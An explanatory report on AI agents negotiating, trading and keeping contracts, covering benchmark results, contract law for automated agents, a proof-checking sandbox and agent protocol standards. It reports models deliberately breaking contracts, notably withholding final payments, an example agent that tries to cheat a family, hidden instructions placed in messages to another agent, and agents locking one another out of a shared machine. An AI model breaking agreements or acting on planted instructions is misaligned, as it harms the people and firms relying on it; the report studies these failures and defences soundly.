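Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Half of the squares in between are red and half are blue. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has 2 green chips for the green corner squares. A player that reaches the opposite corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

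The shortest route takes six moves. A player that starts with 16 chips and spends six has ten left, so it scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. The best possible joint score is 140.

The players can help each other by promising to pay for some of the other's moves. For example, Blue might promise to pay when Red enters a blue square if Red pays when Blue enters a red one. In the basic game, nothing enforces these promises. On average across the models, players failed to make 32 per cent of promised payments that came due, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

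The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. They tried three kinds:

- A trading contract in code lists the squares that each player will pay for. Another language model turns the players' conversation into this list, and both must accept it. The game then makes each payment automatically, and a player that lacks the chip to pay scores zero.
- A trading contract in natural language is simply the players' conversation. Before each move, the other model rereads it and decides whether the move is covered.
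- A points contract commits a player to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal.

Six models played on 80 boards, each against a copy of itself. With trading contracts in code, the average joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum, or from about 108 points to 125.

The form of the contract mattered most on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. Both players finished in 79 per cent of games with contracts in code, 61 per cent without contracts and only 46 per cent with contracts in natural language. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed between them, so they had to arrange the rest during play. They agreed on an average of 1.4 further promises per game with contracts in code, but only 0.7 with contracts in natural language. Players who declined to trade further usually said that their contract already covered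 what they needed, and they said so more often when the contract was in natural language. One likely reason is that players can count the squares listed in a contract in code, but may come away from a friendly conversation thinking that everything is settled.

On other boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Without a deal, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0, so cooperating could add 70 points to their combined score. Suppose Blue needs Red to pay for one square. If each pays for one of the other's squares, both score 70, so Red gains nothing. Both gain if Blue instead pays for two of Red's squares, because Red then finishes with 11 chips and scores 75, while Blue finishes with 9 and scores 65.

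No pair of models managed this on any of the unequal boards without a contract. At least some pairs did cooperate. With Llama Maverick, both players reached the goal in 95 per cent of all games, so Red must often have helped Blue without gaining by it. Trading contracts written in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In 49 per cent of these contracts on unequal boards, each side agreed to pay for the same number of squares. To do better, Red needed to notice that it would save chips by taking a different route, over squares that Blue could pay for.

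Points contracts were much less equal. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player was to receive anything from the other. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it finished an average of 7.4 points ahead. So the models were not consistently generous to a weaker partner. They divided things evenly when an advantage was hard to work out, but often unevenly when they could name a number. More capable models would probably also find the better routes, which might shrink the weaker side's gains from trading contracts.

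The six models date from 2025 and vary in size. All but one played only one game on each board with each type of contract. Enforcement was also automatic and free, unlike a lawsuit.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

A market could avoid haggling if one agent looked after everyone's interests. Paliskara and colleagues found that simulated researchers sharing a computing budget got better results from a single agent than from separate ones. They also compared the two arrangements in three other settings. Separate agents generally did worse there too, but the reasons and remedies varied.

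In one setting, four programmers each wanted a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all four. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 92 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 81 per cent, mainly because they did not put the most valuable corrections first. They reached 97 per cent when the researchers told them the release manager's order of priority, appointed a lead and had it drop the lowest-priority correction at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order.

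Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody's routine appointment. Each caller had their own agent, so 17 to 52 agents used the same calendar. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70.5 per cent of urgent patients, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. The separate agents often had the information they needed but booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving anyone. Being able to message one another did not help. Opus 5 agents that could share information only through the calendar and patients' notes did better, at 81 per cent.

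For the clinic, the researchers gave every agent clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 per cent, higher than the single agent's, although the single agent had worked without these instructions.

In the last setting, which was the most like shopping, groups of 4 to 16 people had their agents arrange a shared meal order or booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents almost always passed the request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent often paid before the request arrived.

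Letting only an appointed lead place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed attempts. When a rule in the ordering system blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, 73.1 per cent of the previously failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when the researchers simply reran them.

Rival companies could adopt some of these remedies more easily than others. A shop or booking site can block payment without the agreement of the buyers' operators. Appointing a lead or setting an order of priority requires the parties to agree on whose needs come first. Using a single agent for everyone requires even more, because each side would have to tell it what it most wants and how much it would pay. Colleagues might share that information, but a buyer and a seller have good reason not to.

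### What trade does to conflict

None of these experiments tested whether agents that trade are less likely to fight, but the bargaining model gives one reason they might be. In the dispute over 100 points' worth of computing time, a split of 60 to 40 was better for both firms than an open fight, yet either firm could gain 5 points by attacking without warning. Suppose the firms also trade, the trade is worth 10 points to each, and an attack would end it. A now gets 60 + 10 = 70 from peace and 65 from a surprise attack, while B gets 50 from peace and 45 from a surprise attack. Neither firm has a reason to attack, and the same is true whenever the trade is worth more than 5 points to each.

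Trade discourages an attack only if the attacker would lose the trade. If A can seize what it used to buy from B, trade gives it no reason to hold back. A also has little to lose if it already plans to change suppliers. An agent that can find a new supplier in seconds is useful to its owner, but it has less reason to keep the peace with any particular supplier.

Trade can also leave one side dependent on the other. Suppose the trade is worth 2 points to A and 30 to B. Without trade, A would accept any share above 45 rather than fight openly, and B would let A have up to 75. With trade, A's minimum falls to 43 and the most B would give up rises to 105, which is more than the whole prize, so B would rather hand over all the computing time than lose the trade. A fight is less likely because more deals are acceptable to both, but almost all the additional deals are bad for B.

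A may not know how much B depends on the trade, either. It might demand more than B can accept and threaten to stop trading unless B agrees. The threat could breach a supply contract, but B may be unable to wait for a court to rule.

Dependence on the other side and a weaker model harm a party in different ways. In Project Deal, people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, tended to get worse prices within the range both sides would have accepted. Dependence changes which prices a party will accept, so a better negotiator can only partly make up for it. A small firm might suffer from both if it buys from a large firm with a stronger model and many other customers.

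Finding another supplier can reduce dependence, even if that supplier is more expensive. If B could replace 25 of the 30 points elsewhere, it would lose only 5 points without A. The most it would give up to avoid a fight would then fall from 105 points to 80.

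## Do AI agents keep their agreements, and what can make them?

In the experiments where contracts worked best, the agents could not break them because the researchers' software collected every payment. Contracts outscored the other arrangements in *CoopEval*, and contracts in code did better than contracts in ordinary language in CT-Bench. Most business contracts have no such software, so the parties have to carry them out themselves. A caterer that agrees to supply lunches for a month has to cook them, and the customer has to pay.

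*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when nothing enforces their contracts. In the test, ContractSim, two agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language and are then supposed to carry it out.

### A catering contract over eleven weeks

In the main version, one agent represents a customer with $200 to spend and the other a caterer. The customer needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five production weeks, which alternate with six payment weeks. The caterer makes the dishes from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The agents can negotiate for up to 50 rounds, but once they have signed, they cannot talk, renegotiate or give refunds.

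The researchers varied how uncertain the caterer's costs were. In the most uncertain settings, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3 a unit, an order for six units may bring only three, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil before the next production week. The caterer pays for everything it orders, including units that never arrive. Only the caterer sees these prices and losses, so the customer cannot tell a caterer that had bad luck from one that kept the money.

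Sajja and colleagues compared the models with three reference players whose moves they calculated:

- The complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, and accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of failing through bad luck.
- The exploiter takes what a complier provides and gives nothing in return. As a caterer it collects payments and never cooks, and as a customer it never pays.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops dealing.

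A caterer that cheated a customer that kept paying regardless earned $145 on average, compared with $50 for an honest caterer. Against a conditional complier, which stopped paying after the first missed delivery, a cheating caterer earned $56, compared with $49 for an honest one. Stopping payment therefore removed most of the gain from cheating, but the caterer still kept the first payment.

A customer that never paid did worse than an honest one, even against a caterer that always complied, because the caterers had little money of their own and soon couldn't buy ingredients. A customer that wants to cheat does better if it waits until the food has arrived.

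### The contracts that the models negotiated

The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in all nine possible ways. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts could be expected to leave a party worse off than if it had made no deal.

Almost all the problems came from uncertainty. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, every pairing's contracts benefited both sides on average. In the two highly uncertain settings, this was true of only 3 of the 9 pairings in one and 7 of the 9 in the other, where the caterer started with more money and the customer valued the food more.

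Private information does not fully explain the models' failures. Sajja and colleagues also tried a simple bargaining program that starts with a high target and gradually lowers it. In the most uncertain settings, the program could reach contracts that benefited both sides when the models often could not, even though it did not see the other side's private information either.

### How often the models broke contracts

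For the second half of the test, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves so that poor bargaining would not affect the results. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first when its partner was a conditional complier.

| Model | As customer | As caterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

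In the same roles, the conditional complier never broke a contract first as a customer, and did so in 2.8 per cent of games as a caterer.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment, which was due after all the food had arrived. The caterer could not retaliate because the contract was over. GPT-5.6 Sol ended up with an average of $366, counting the value of the food and its remaining money, compared with $344 for the conditional complier. Chupilkin's models reasoned similarly about a known last round, but they attacked long before it.

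The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classify their first breaches. It judged 94 per cent of the customers' breaches to be deliberate. Of the caterers' breaches, it judged 56 per cent to be deliberate, 36 per cent to be planning failures, such as running out of an ingredient, and the rest to be misreadings of the contract. As caterers, Opus 5 broke contracts mostly on purpose and Gemini mostly through bad planning. These figures are rough, because the classifier made only one pass and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

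The agents were no more reliable when contracts were easier to keep. They broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling the terms as when it had a 55 per cent chance.

The models were better at protecting themselves. They stopped cooperating in at least 89.5 per cent of the games where an exploiter had cheated them, although Opus 5 as a caterer lost an average of almost $20 before it stopped.

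The setting also seemed to affect how often some models broke the contract first. Sajja and colleagues retold one of the highly uncertain catering games as a deal between an AI start-up and a company that rents out computing power, and multiplied every sum of money by 1,000. Across both roles and all three reference players, Opus 5 broke the contract first in 57 per cent of games, up from 32 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 70 per cent, up from 58 per cent. Gemini's rate changed little. The story and the sums changed together, so either could explain the increases.

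The test gave the models no reason to be honest. It instructed them to maximise their own payoff, and they faced no court, no reputational damage and no later contract with the same partner. The results are therefore a poor guide to how these models behave under other instructions, but they are a reason to be wary of an agent whose operator has told it to get the best result it can.

### Telling agents to keep their word

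The researchers then added a sentence to the models' instructions. One version told the model not to break the contract first and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. Another told it that the game would repeat and that if it broke a contract, it might lose future contracts with the same partner. With such instructions, the models broke contracts first in only 2.8 to 13.1 per cent of games.

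The models also earned less. With both instructions, most customers' earnings fell to about what the conditional complier earned, so they lost roughly what they had gained by cheating. Caterers earned much less than the conditional complier, probably because they managed their stock less well than the reference player and could no longer make up for it by skipping deliveries.

The warning about future contracts worked even though it was untrue, because each game used a fresh agent that never met its partner again. An operator that wants an honest agent can therefore make it considerably more honest by adding one sentence to its instructions. This gives the other side little assurance, because an operator's instructions are private and easy to change.

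### Events that a contract leaves out

Some breaches happen because the contract did not cover what happened. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what the parties should do in some situations, or requires something that has become impossible. For example, a caterer may have agreed to supply three pastas in a week when most of its basil fails to arrive. Unless the contract has a clause about shortages, even an honest caterer will break it.

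Such a clause could let the caterer replace each missing pasta with two soups, lower the next payment, or move the missing dishes to the following week. None of the contracts the models negotiated had one. The models added some when the researchers suggested it, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to keep.

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why even a skilled drafter would find it hard to write a contract that covers everything. The parties do not know every event that might matter. The number of combinations also grows very fast. Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each may call for different terms. Finally, sometimes only one party sees an event. If a contract excuses the caterer whenever basil runs short, and only the caterer knows how much basil arrived, the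 caterer has a reason to report a shortage even when there is none.

### Paying to leave

Sandholm and Lesser propose letting either party leave a contract for a price that both agree on at the start. They call this a leveled commitment contract, because a higher price makes the commitment stronger. Each party decides from its own situation whether leaving is worth the price, so nobody has to list future events or prove that one has happened.

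This can make a deal possible where a binding contract could not. Suppose one agent wants to buy a service that another sells, and each will receive one outside offer tomorrow. The buyer's offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the seller's any price from 0 to 110. If they wait, the buyer will pay 50 on average and the seller will receive 55. The buyer therefore won't commit to paying more than 50 and the seller won't commit to accepting less than 55, so no fixed price suits both.

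Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, but the buyer can leave for an outside offer of 30 and the seller for one of 20. Each sees its own outside offer, and the seller decides first.

- The buyer leaves if its other offer is below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which has a probability of 0.225.
- If the seller were sure that the buyer would stay, it would leave for any offer above 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But if the seller stays and the buyer leaves, the seller collects 30 and can still take its other offer. It is therefore worth waiting unless the offer is above about 87, which has a probability of 0.21.

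With penalties included, the buyer now pays about 45.8 on average instead of 50, and the seller receives about 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because they usually keep the contract when their other offers are poor, and one of them leaves when it gets a very good offer.

The seller's reluctance to leave first can leave it with less money. With an offer of 80, for instance, it stays in the hope that the buyer will leave, even though it would get 60 after paying the penalty and only 52.5 from the contract. Sandholm and Lesser note that two parties may keep a contract that each would be better off paying to leave. They prove that contracts with such penalties can still be better for both parties than a binding one.

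In ContractSim, an Opus 5 agent acting as a caterer delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients, and then stopped. If its contract had included an exit price, the agent could have left openly and compensated the customer.

But an agent that withholds its last payment may withhold an exit payment too. So the money has to be in escrow from the start, which ties up funds a small firm may need. Somebody also still has to check whether the food arrived.

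### Whose promise is it?

If no money is in escrow, the injured party may have to go to court, which must then decide who made the promise. The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) addresses this question, but it is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under the template, a court may not reject a contract merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The agent is never a party to the contract. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". So when two firms' agents agree on a delivery, the contract is between the firms.

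Determining which firm or person an agent acted for can be harder. The model law first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on, including the rules of a platform they both use. If there is no such procedure, it attributes the agent's action to the person who used the agent to take it. Courts can consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

These factors may conflict. Pine AI, for example, controls the agent that argues about bills for its users, but the users benefit from any discount. Under the model law, the answer in such cases depends on the circumstances and on existing law about acting for others, so it is safer to settle the question beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for automated contracts between businesses,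 but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

Some places already have laws on agreements between software agents. Ohio's version of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Trellis reproduces, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what the agents did or of the resulting terms. A firm in Ohio therefore cannot get out of a contract simply by showing that none of its staff knew about it.

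Agents also make mistakes. Under the model law, an agent's action still counts as the firm's even if the result was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if the firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

Suppose a hotel's agent malfunctions and offers a €900 room for €9. The hotel could probably refuse to honour the price, because a guest who accepts should realise that something has gone wrong. Its case would be much weaker if the agent had offered the room for €700, which looks like an ordinary discount. The same reasoning might also protect a buyer whose agent agreed to a bad price because the seller had hidden instructions in its messages, since the seller would know why the agent had agreed.

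It is less clear what a firm "knew" if only its agent saw the offer. While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and how the person used it, but decided to leave the question to judges.

### Why the operator's liability does not motivate the agent

Under the model law, a firm also cannot excuse a breach by saying that an automated system committed it. But *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that legal obligations do not by themselves give an AI agent a reason to care about breaking them. When a company loses a case over a breach its agent caused, the company pays the damages and the agent loses nothing.

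Punishing the agent would achieve little. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, note that operators typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it. By the time a court rules, the agent may have been gone for a year.

Liability can still affect the agent through its operator. A company that expects to pay for breaches has a reason to test its agents, limit what they can do and add the kind of instruction that worked in ContractSim. Liability gives an operator little reason to do this if it expects to get away with a breach. Few caterers would sue over the last payment on a contract worth less than $200, and a dishonest operator could withhold that payment from thousands of caterers. An honest operator's agent can also break contracts, since some models in ContractSim did so even after the researchers had told them not to.

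Ye and Tan recommend software that stops an agent automatically when it exceeds a limit on money, time or computing. They describe a system of four agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A spending limit would have stopped them sooner. But stopping an agent does not make it keep its agreement, and the other party still doesn't get what it was promised.

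Insurance could cover losses when an AI agent breaks an agreement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* mentions it as one way to share losses, and notes that its value depends on which events the policy covers, what evidence proves a claim and whether the money will be available. Insurers could charge more to cover agents that do badly in tests like ContractSim, which would give operators a reason to improve them. If everyone paid the same premium, insured operators would have less reason to prevent breaches.

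Neither insurance nor damages can undo every harm. If an agent sends someone's passport details to a criminal, a payment does not make those details private again.

### Checking each action before it runs

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes preventing breaches instead. Its main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency runs its own agent, and the family cannot inspect it. The contract has these terms:

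- The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The agency receives a separate €300 fee once there are confirmed bookings for all three nights and a visa.
- The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

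The agency's agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock. Before signing, both sides use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running, so it matters less who owns the computer. They also choose a language model and a fixed prompt for rating hotels. The Airlock then takes custody of the passport and the €300. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls, such as one for booking a room.

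Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that doing so will keep the contract. The Airlock itself writes the statement that needs proof. Let C(s) mean that all the terms hold in situation s. The agent has to prove, for every situation s that fits what it can see and every situation s′ that the action could lead to, that

C(s) → C(s′)

The proof must also allow for possible changes while the Airlock is checking it. The action runs only if the proof is correct; otherwise, the agent receives an error message.

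For a hotel booking, much of this is simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed €900 and a new booking could cost up to m euros including fees, it has to prove that 900 + m ≤ 2,000, so it can spend up to €1,100 on that booking. The contract doesn't need a limit for each night, because the agent can divide the budget as it likes as long as it proves that each step is safe.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* illustrates this with an agent that tries to cheat:

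1. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses.
2. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5.
3. It finds another hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for €900.
4. An email that claims to come from the visa office tells the agent to send the passport to a new address. The agent tries to do so, and the Airlock refuses because the contract does not list that recipient.
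5. The agent tries to collect the €300 while the visa is still pending. The Airlock refuses again.
6. When the visa and all the bookings are in place, the agent proves that the job is complete. The Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

The Airlock blocks both actions because they would break the terms, without having to identify the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as a fraud.

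This would have stopped the most common form of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in ContractSim, because the customer's last payment would already have been in escrow. It would not have made a caterer cook, because the Airlock can block forbidden actions but can't force an agent to act. If an agent did nothing until the deadline, the family would get its €300 back but have no trip.

### What the proof leaves to trust

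*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that the terms hold throughout the contract, whatever the agent attempts, even if it is malicious or has been hijacked by a fraudulent message. A computer has checked the proof, but the proof relies on assumptions about everything around the agent.

A contract's wording has to express what the parties want. If it requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match, an agent could prove that it had met the terms even though the trip it arranged was useless. Even "confirmed booking" could mean either that the hotel once sent a confirmation or that it is still holding the room. An AI system could help by showing the parties examples of bad outcomes that the draft would allow, but the parties would still have to recognize that they did not want them.

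The description of each tool has to cover everything the tool might do. The budget proof assumes a hotel cannot charge more than the booked amount. If the payment service lets the hotel add a cleaning fee later, the family may spend more than €2,000 even though the proof is valid.

The parties must also trust the model that rates the hotels. The Airlock records the model's first answer, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. But a hotel could write its description to impress the model, and the contract would treat a rating of 8 as correct even if the hotel was terrible.

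Finally, the Airlock has to work as designed. Its code is open and the part that checks proofs is small, so experts can examine both. Remote attestation shows the parties which program is running, but not whether that program has flaws.

These are still easier to trust than a stranger's agent. Experts can examine a payment tool once, and thousands of contracts can then use it. Nobody could examine every new agent as thoroughly, and an agent's behaviour might change with its next update.

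It is not yet clear how practical the system would be. An agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act, even if the action is harmless. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does not test how often this would happen or what resources the proofs would require. It also develops the method for only one agent under one contract, so extending it to a long supply chain would take further work.

### Strict enforcement when circumstances change

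The travel contract shows how strict enforcement can go wrong even if every part works. The agent books a €900 room while the visa is still pending. If the consulate then refuses the visa, the family gets back its €300 fee, but the contract does not cover cancelling the hotel. The family may have to pay for a room it cannot use, although nobody has broken the agreement.

A human travel agent would probably have booked a refundable room or waited for the visa. The family could have required this in the contract, but only if it had thought of the problem beforehand. Strict enforcement makes such gaps more harmful, because the software carries out the contract even when both sides can see that its terms no longer make sense.

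Allowing renegotiation would help in such cases, but it would also let one party pressure the other. A caterer could agree to a low price and then demand twice as much on the morning of a wedding, when the customer has no time to find anyone else. A contract protects the customer partly because the caterer cannot reopen it. Sajja and colleagues ruled out renegotiation in ContractSim and left it for later research, so their results do not show how agents would use it.

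An exit price avoids some of this pressure, because the parties set it before either depends on the other. The wedding caterer could leave, but it would owe a known sum. That sum would have to be high enough to pay for an emergency replacement, and a caterer with uncertain costs might then refuse to sign.

Strict enforcement makes the most sense for terms that are easy to state and whose breach money cannot repair, such as who may see a passport. The parties are unlikely to want an exception to such a term, and a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay. The value of quantities and delivery dates changes with prices and other offers, and money can make up for most failures, so an exit price with the money held in escrow is usually better for those terms. One contract can combine the two, using the Airlock to protect the passport and letting either side cancel the trip for a fee.

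## What could shared safety standards for agents cover?

The family in the travel example could protect its passport because its contract listed who was allowed to see it. Most deals between agents are too small to justify drafting such detailed terms. A shared standard would supply basic safety terms to every agent whose operator adopts it, including agents that have never met. So far, companies have made much more progress on how agents exchange messages than on how agents should treat one another.

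### How one agent hires another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies hand work to each other. For example, a café's agent could ask a printing firm's agent to produce new menus. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps.

1. The café's agent fetches the printer's agent card, a file that normally sits at a standard address on the printer's website. The card names the provider, lists the jobs its agent can do and states how a customer's agent must identify itself.
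2. The café's agent logs in by one of those methods and sends a message with the order.
3. The printer's agent either answers at once, perhaps with a price, or opens a task with its own number.
4. The café's agent follows the task's status. The task can pause at "input required" if the printer needs to know the paper size, or at "authorisation required" if it needs further credentials. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
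5. The result arrives as a file or as data, such as a proof of the menu.

Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, in June 2025. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and databases. The A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) argues that the move protects A2A from control by any single vendor.

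They also reported that more than 150 organisations back the A2A protocol, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. But an organisation can back a standard without running agents on it. Rijo counted only 5 of 22 AI firms as users in November 2026. Neither figure measures how many deals the agents of different companies make through A2A.

### What the protocol leaves open

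A2A settles the format of messages, how the customer's agent identifies itself and whether it has permission to proceed, but not whether either agent is honest. If the printer promises delivery within 24 hours on its card, the protocol doesn't test that promise. A status of "completed" means only that the printer's agent has reported the job as complete. The café's agent sees what the printer's agent chooses to return, but not its reasoning, memory or tools.

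The protocol also sets few limits on what the agents may do to each other. The printer's agent could hide an instruction in the menu proof telling the café's agent to approve a higher price, and the message would still have the correct format.

A2A also doesn't provide a remedy when something goes wrong. If the menus arrive with last year's prices, the café's agent would have to open a new task to complain, because a task that has ended accepts no further messages. The printer's agent could reject the new task.

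These gaps are reasonable in a protocol for exchanging messages. A safety standard could fill them by requiring a verified operator, declared authority, a list of forbidden actions, a duty to stop and report problems, and rules for fair bargaining.

### Who is behind the agent?

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*).

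One obstacle is that people often give an agent their own password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* explains that a shop may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and that it becomes hard to establish later who did what. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and reputation depends on the same link.

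Companies can already do much of this for agents inside their own systems. Customers' agents are harder, because a shop has little control over how they identify themselves, and work on suitable credentials is at an early stage. NIST has started with the easier case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project that would at first leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", which for most companies includes a stranger's agent. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), but the project was still being planned in November.

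### How much authority should an agent declare?

The other side can know who operates an agent without knowing what the agent may agree to. Booth and colleagues therefore asked how an agent could prove that it is authorized to take a particular action, and what should happen when it passes that authority on.

Suppose the café lets its agent spend €500 on menus, and the agent hires a design agent with a budget of €200. A good standard would ensure that the design agent can't commit more than €200, even if it hires another agent. It would also make a stolen credential useless. Many agents now carry credentials that work for anyone who has them, but NIST points to newer methods that tie a credential to its rightful holder.

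Having agents declare the limits of their authority could prevent some of the disputes about mistaken orders that UNCITRAL's model law leaves to judges. If a printer could see that a café's agent had no authority to spend more than €500, it could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's order for €5,000.

But a declared limit also shows the printer how high a price it can hold out for. The café's system could instead confirm only whether its agent may agree to a particular price. The printer's agent might then find the limit by trying €400, €450 and €500 in turn, so the system should answer only about an offer the printer has already signed.

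### Forbidden actions and a duty to stop

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may get around them by exploiting a security flaw or using credentials left unsecured. A standard could forbid such conduct whatever the agent's task. It could also forbid hiding instructions in a message to another agent, pretending to be a person, and cutting off another agent's access, as the Claude agents did when they locked one another out of a shared machine.

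Messages and logs can show whether an agent broke any of these rules, but not easily whether it "acted in good faith", which is why Singh preferred to define commitments by what happens in the world. The system in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* can block a forbidden action, but only if the agent is working inside its sealed environment. Somebody would have to check the conduct of agents running on their operators' own machines.

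A duty to stop could be partly modelled on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence, strengthening containment before a restart, contacting affected parties and notifying the government. These practices are for operators, but a version for agents might require an agent that discovers a serious problem to stop, save its records, tell both operators and wait.

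Such a rule would have to cover more than the US practices do. Those practices concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise its operator's controls. So they don't cover a supplier's agent that cheats on its operator's orders, or a buyer's agent that follows a seller's hidden instructions. Both are serious risks when agents of different operators meet.

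Agents could also misuse a duty to stop. A supplier's agent that agreed to too low a price might falsely report a safety problem the day before delivery. Requiring the supplier to pay full compensation for every delay would discourage false alarms, but it would also discourage honest agents from reporting real problems. The standard might excuse a short pause, such as one day for a person to investigate, and apply the contract's ordinary terms after that.

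### Rules for bargaining

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how an agent should represent a client, including how lawyers press a client's case while seeking a reasonable outcome. The company has explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". These details come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

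NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to grant them without thinking. An agent that asks its user about every offer may therefore protect the user less than one that asks only when a deal would go beyond the signed terms.

Lawyers' rules also help to separate lying from bluffing. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but a claim about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as one. Under a similar rule, an agent selling a bicycle could call €450 its final price when it would take €400, but could not claim that old brakes were new. The buyer can inspect the brakes but can't see the seller's true limit, so a ban on bluffing about price would be hard to enforce.

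Users would probably lose little if their agents bargained less ruthlessly. Project Swap, Anthropic's book market, involved 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus produced a gain six times as large.

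Rules of conduct alone would do little to help a person whose agent runs on a weaker model. Anthropic's researchers pointed to human brokers as a possible guide. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. A licence would protect people from very poor agents, but a licensed agent could still lose to a much better one.

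### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Agents can all follow the rules without any of them being responsible for the overall result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Claude agents that shared a goal. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

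No program could do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, which gives a minimum of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

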